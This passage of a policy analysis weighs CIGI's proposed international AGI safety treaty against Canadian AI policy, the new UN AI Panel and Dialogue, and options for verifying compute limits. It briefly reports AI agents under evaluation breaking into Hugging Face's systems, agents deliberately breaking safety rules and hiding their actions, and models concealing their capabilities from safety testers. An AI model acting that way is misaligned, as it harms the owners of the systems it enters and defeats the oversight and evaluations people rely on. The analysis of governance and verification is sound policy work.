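Others have made similar proposals. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends a binding agreement among middle powers that would not need the superpowers' cooperation at first. It contrasts this with the "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker state allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. The workshop participants who hoped to stay on good terms with the United States proposed much the same strategy.

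### The Privy Council Office and the AI Safety Institute

CIGI's clearest success in Canada is gaining access to the federal government. The Privy Council Office, which is at the centre of that government, agreed to co-host a day that included discussion of human extinction. But governments often explore possible futures without endorsing anyone's recommendations. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy.

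The federal budget of April 2024 announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute and included $50 million for it. Cass-Beggs (2024), in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, then proposed eight design principles, including scientific independence, close contact with government experts and cooperation with similar institutes abroad. Because this advice came after the announcement, it could have affected only the institute's design.

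The institute opened in November 2024. A month later, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) wrote in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* that it had many of the features recommended by experts, "including by CIGI in April". One of its two research streams funds work at Canada's three main AI institutes, as Cass-Beggs had suggested, and the institute joined an international network. But the resemblance is weak evidence that CIGI changed anything, because these were fairly obvious choices. Canada already had the AI institutes, and the network existed before the Canadian institute opened.

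CIGI's more distinctive requests are a better test of its influence. Cass-Beggs had asked for a central body in government to turn the institute's research into policy. After the launch, da Mota and Cass-Beggs were still asking the institute to put the most severe global risks first and to study international governance as well as technology. At the workshop in March 2025, a participant proposed an "AI mission office", which suggests there was still demand for a central body on AI.

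### Citations and Canadian policy

The scenarios have had some effect on public debate. In August 2026, the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* collected short responses to Canada's new AI strategy. Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security cited the workshop as evidence that the strategy had missed the most important national security dangers, such as loss of control and war between great powers. Da Mota also contributed, but wrote about trust in knowledge and did not mention the scenarios. Devlen also pointed to more than thirty MPs and senators who had called superintelligence a national security priority, but their statement was part of a separate campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI and did not result from CIGI's work.

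Devlen used the workshop to criticise the government, which suggests that the workshop's message had not reached the strategy. Carney launched the strategy on June 4, 2026, more than a year after the workshop. The main aims of the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* are trust, economic opportunity and sovereignty, and it sets a target of raising business adoption of AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. The government promises $50 million to expand the AI Safety Institute's work on emerging risks, technical research and evaluations of AI models. It also plans to work with leading AI companies and foreign partners against cyber and national security threats from advanced AI. These commitments fit CIGI's advice, but many other people wanted them too. The chapters on safety and international partnerships contain no proposal for a treaty or for limits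 on AGI.

On international cooperation, the government has adopted something like CIGI's coalition, but for a different purpose. Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 and want other trusted allies to join. Members would share AI models, computing infrastructure and research, and reduce their dependence on the dominant companies. They would also agree on standards for evaluating AI, which could be useful if they ever negotiated limits. But the alliance is meant to help its members build and sell AI. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the announcement of the strategy, lists research, talent, computing power and procurement as examples of cooperation with allies. Later that month, BetaKit noted, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, although he had called at Davos for middle powers to work together.

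CIGI's own fellows have noticed the gap. Marijan's *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* argues that Canada needs more than an economic strategy if it wants to help shape the rules for AI. Eom's *AI for All, Security for Whom* (2026) finds that the plan uses the language of security but is built as industrial policy. A writer for Just Security agrees that the strategy fails to address the extreme risk from AGI, but adds that middle powers have little control over that risk. If that is right, the omission is less of a mistake than Devlen thinks. Devlen argues instead that a country that will not build AGI has all the more reason to shape the rules while it can. In August, he hoped that Canada's long-awaited National Security Strategy would address the subject.

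## The UN's AI bodies and the disputes over a binding treaty

In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues hoped that the AI safety summits and UN consultations would take up their proposals. The UN has since created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Neither can make binding rules.

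Governments agreed to create both bodies in September 2024, in a non-binding agreement called the Global Digital Compact. They settled the details in August 2025 in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which limits them to non-military AI. CIGI's treaty has no such limit, so a government that built a dangerous system for its armed forces could breach the Safety Protocol, but the system would be outside the UN bodies' mandates.

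### The Panel

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. António Guterres is stepping down as Secretary-General. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of his successor critical. Under the current rules, the successor will recommend the next members.

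Each year the Panel writes a summary report, and it can add briefs on particular topics. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can warn that a type of AI system is dangerous but cannot tell governments to ban it. It works from existing research, and its mandate gives it no right to demand information from AI companies.

The Panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, covering seven areas, from AI science to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report describes a dilemma for policy makers, who need evidence to act but may act too late if they wait for it to become clear.

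The Panel's first brief, in September, was closer to CIGI's concerns. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel found that the way developers now train AI agents can leave them with goals that nobody gave them, and that agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. This gives CIGI's central worry more official support than it had in 2024.

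The UN does not review or approve the AI Panel's findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow, but it makes the conclusions harder for governments to dismiss. The AI Panel could respond to an incident within months, but no government would have to accept its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose authority if they fail to balance the two.

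### The Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue can meet for at most two days a year. The General Assembly asked it to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to narrow the digital divides between and within countries. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of its seven listed topics.

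The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw emerging agreement. The first is that AI is promising for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity. The second is that reducing unequal access to computing power, data and skills requires sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and children in particular, need protection. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

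None of this limits what anyone may build. Before the meeting, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) called for a process that would lead to action in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars found very little in the participants' statements about a forum to keep AI from threatening peace or security. They write that universal access to AI is the theme that could produce commitments.

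The second Dialogue will be held in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of holding talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the first co-chairs reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of such governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

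### What has no UN counterpart

The Panel does part of the job that CIGI gives to its Commission, and the Dialogue does a much smaller part of the Council's job. The other three institutions have no counterpart among the new bodies.

| CIGI's institution | Nearest new UN body | Functions still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The Panel | Rating the risk of types of AI system for regulators to use |
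| Council | The Dialogue | Setting limits on risk and deciding on sanctions |
| Agency | None | Writing licensing standards, accrediting national bodies, monitoring compliance |
| Laboratory | None | Building and running systems too risky for companies |
| Adjudicator | None | Settling disputes and proposing penalties |

The Dialogue is more like the convention's Conference of the Parties than its Council, because it is a regular meeting open to every state. But a Conference of the Parties reviews how members carry out a treaty, and the Dialogue has no treaty to review.

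In theory, older UN bodies could fill some of these gaps. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The International Court of Justice can settle disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, but there are no global rules on AI safety for it to apply.

An advisory body to the Secretary-General had already suggested regular scientific assessments of AI in a December 2023 interim report, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite, so the overlap between the Panel and the Commission is not evidence of CIGI's influence. If either side borrowed the idea, it was more likely CIGI. A CIGI expert contributed to the Council of Councils' *Global Perspectives on the AI for Good Global Summit* (2024), a set of short commentaries ahead of a UN agency's conference, but this was not a submission to the UN. It is unclear whether CIGI has made any formal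 submission to the Panel or the Dialogue.

### World leaders in September 2026

AI was a major subject when the General Assembly opened in September 2026. On September 21, the day the Panel released its brief, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On September 23 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

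*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) is the source for this account. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, and his headline goes further than the events he describes. The leaders' reported remarks concern human control and the pace of development, and none mentions superintelligence or proposes banning it. Aguirre's own demands are much closer to the Safety Protocol, and include licences before development and a halt to AI that improves itself. The declaration shows that some governments share CIGI's concern about control, but 22 countries are a small minority of the UN's 193 members. It is also much easier for governments to agree that people should control AI than to agree to stop building it.

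### Is a framework convention the right instrument?

A broad convention lets states bargain across subjects. Countries without an AI industry mostly want access and capacity, while those most worried about catastrophe want limits on dangerous systems, and a single convention could offer both groups something. Negotiating one need not take long. Governments negotiated the climate convention in about 15 months, largely because it required little of them.

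Villalobos and Maas compare this approach with a piecemeal one, in which states make separate treaties on individual issues, with no continuing process for adding to them. Every new danger would need a new negotiation, a serious drawback when the technology changes this quickly. Their hybrid would include specific duties where states already agree, so the convention would not be empty.

States converge on capacity, access and the protection of children, so a hybrid based on the Geneva results would have detailed duties on those subjects and general language about catastrophic risk. CIGI wants almost the reverse. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expected states to agree somewhat more easily on safety than on other subjects. The first Dialogue does not support that expectation, but it was not a fair test because the General Assembly had directed the meeting towards development.

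The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, offers better evidence because it has completed a binding AI treaty. It began the process in spring 2022 and included observer states from outside Europe, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. The negotiations took roughly two years, and the convention opened for signature in September 2024. That is quick for a treaty, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota now think AGI could be only one or two years away.

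The negotiators also made large concessions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues noted in 2024 that each country can decide how to apply the Council of Europe's convention to private companies. The text exempts activities that protect national security, excludes national defence, and generally does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet in use. CIGI's tiers would apply before a company trained a model. A state could therefore comply with the convention while a company on its territory trained a system that CIGI would prohibit.

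The treaty's concessions protect companies, security agencies and early research, which are the main targets of the Safety Protocol, so negotiators would probably face the same demands again. Supporters of CIGI's approach can reply that this treaty was about human rights, and that governments might accept firmer rules to prevent mass death.

Some alternatives are less ambitious. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping institutions rather than a single solution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a narrower treaty that would require strict oversight of training above a set amount of computing power. Negotiators would have fewer subjects to argue about, but also less to offer countries without AI companies.

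In a 2024 paper for CIGI, David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb urge philanthropists to create an interim international AI institution rather than wait for governments. Donors can move faster than diplomats because grants don't need ratification. But a private institution could not license companies or inspect them without their permission. CIGI's criticism of AI companies, that a small, unelected group is making decisions for the world, would also apply to it. The case for such a body has changed since 2024, because the Panel now does some of the scientific work and has a better claim to represent the world. Donors could probably contribute more by paying for the technical work that an inspection agency would need.

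The second Dialogue will provide some evidence about which approach is realistic. If governments agree on even one specific safety measure, such as reporting serious AI incidents to each other, a hybrid convention could build on it. If they again agree only on capacity and cooperation, a narrow treaty among fewer states would look like the better way to get safety rules.

### Starting without the United States and China

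Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of countries adopt the Safety Protocol first and aim for universal membership later. They do not say whether the group must include the United States or China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute is an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

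Scher and colleagues make the simpler argument that a treaty covering 100 countries but not the United States and China would leave most of the danger in place, because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese and one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to endanger everyone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for their approach. It took effect in 1970 with the United States and the Soviet Union as members, and China and France joined in 1992.

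But their approach depends on the US and Chinese governments, which are increasingly divided, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that China has at least expressed support for a UN-led process to create an international AI institution. Supporting an institution is much easier, however, than accepting limits on Chinese companies. After Trump's speech in September, American membership looks very unlikely while he is president.

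A core group could use that time to write rules and train inspectors, so that a treaty would be ready if opinion changed in Washington or Beijing. Canada led a comparable effort in the 1990s, when it hosted the signing of a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the treaty still helped because every country that gave up landmines made its own land safer. However, a country that gives up superintelligence gains little safety if another country builds it.

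The core group's strongest asset could be the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. In the 2024 paper's scenario of fast progress, the licensing system would have to keep computing power away from outsiders, and a group that included these suppliers might be able to do that. However, all of them depend on the United States for security or technology, so cutting off American companies would be very risky for them.

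A small group would also have a legitimacy problem. CIGI's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* argues that poorer countries have a stake in the most advanced systems, even though companies elsewhere build nearly all of them. If a few wealthy middle powers wrote the rules and invited everyone else to sign, they would repeat the exclusion that CIGI criticises and find it harder to reach universal membership. In Geneva, developing countries asked for access and capacity, so they would probably want some of both in return for accepting limits. Similarly, under the nuclear treaty, states that renounced nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

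These approaches are partly compatible, because middle powers can prepare a treaty while others try to bring the United States and China together. The main disagreement is over whether a core group should accept burdensome limits before the two powers join. That makes sense only if the group's members can slow down the leading developers, and a commitment from the chip suppliers would be the best evidence that they can.

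### Can anyone verify compliance?

In their 2024 paper, Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the rules may require measuring how computing power is used worldwide, and that many of the technologies for this need significant research. They also want better tools to detect dangerous abilities in new models. They do not explain how their proposed Agency would catch a state determined to cheat.

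Computing power is still the most promising thing to monitor. Advanced chips are expensive physical objects that a few companies make, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues base their proposed agreement on monitoring computing power. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility.

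A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second during training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, but 1,000 would need only 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of nearly every advanced chip, because a state that hid 1,000 of them could break the training limit within a month.

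The limit would also become less effective as training methods improved. If training became three times as efficient each year (an invented but plausible rate), then after three years a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that makes superintelligence easier to build. This closes a gap in the agreement but is much harder to verify, since a few researchers are harder to detect than a data centre.

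In a 2025 report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, through methods such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these at once. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. They focus on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so their methods might miss the smaller hidden cluster in the example above.

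Proposals from 2026 are more modest. Bello wants Canada and the European Union to use their summit in Montreal to demand more information about unreleased models. The company heads requested common testing standards and incident disclosure at the Security Council, which would also help inspectors compare companies. But a state can't rely on a rival state's companies to report their own violations.

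Tracking chips alone would not be enough for CIGI's system, because licences would also depend on safety evaluations. The Panel's September brief warns that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity. A company could honestly submit a model for testing and receive a licence because the model concealed what it could do.

Verification does not have to be perfect. Arms-control negotiators have often aimed to detect a serious violation early enough for other countries to respond. That is harder with AI, because a hidden training run could finish in weeks, while a new nuclear arsenal takes years to build.

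Before agreeing on a treaty, two rival governments could run a trial in which joint inspectors monitor a working data centre while a separate team tries to hide a prohibited training run there. The trial would show whether the inspectors could catch the team without learning the secrets of the company running the data centre. Fear of exposing such secrets is one of the main reasons a state might refuse inspection. The trial could not show whether either state had an undeclared data centre elsewhere.
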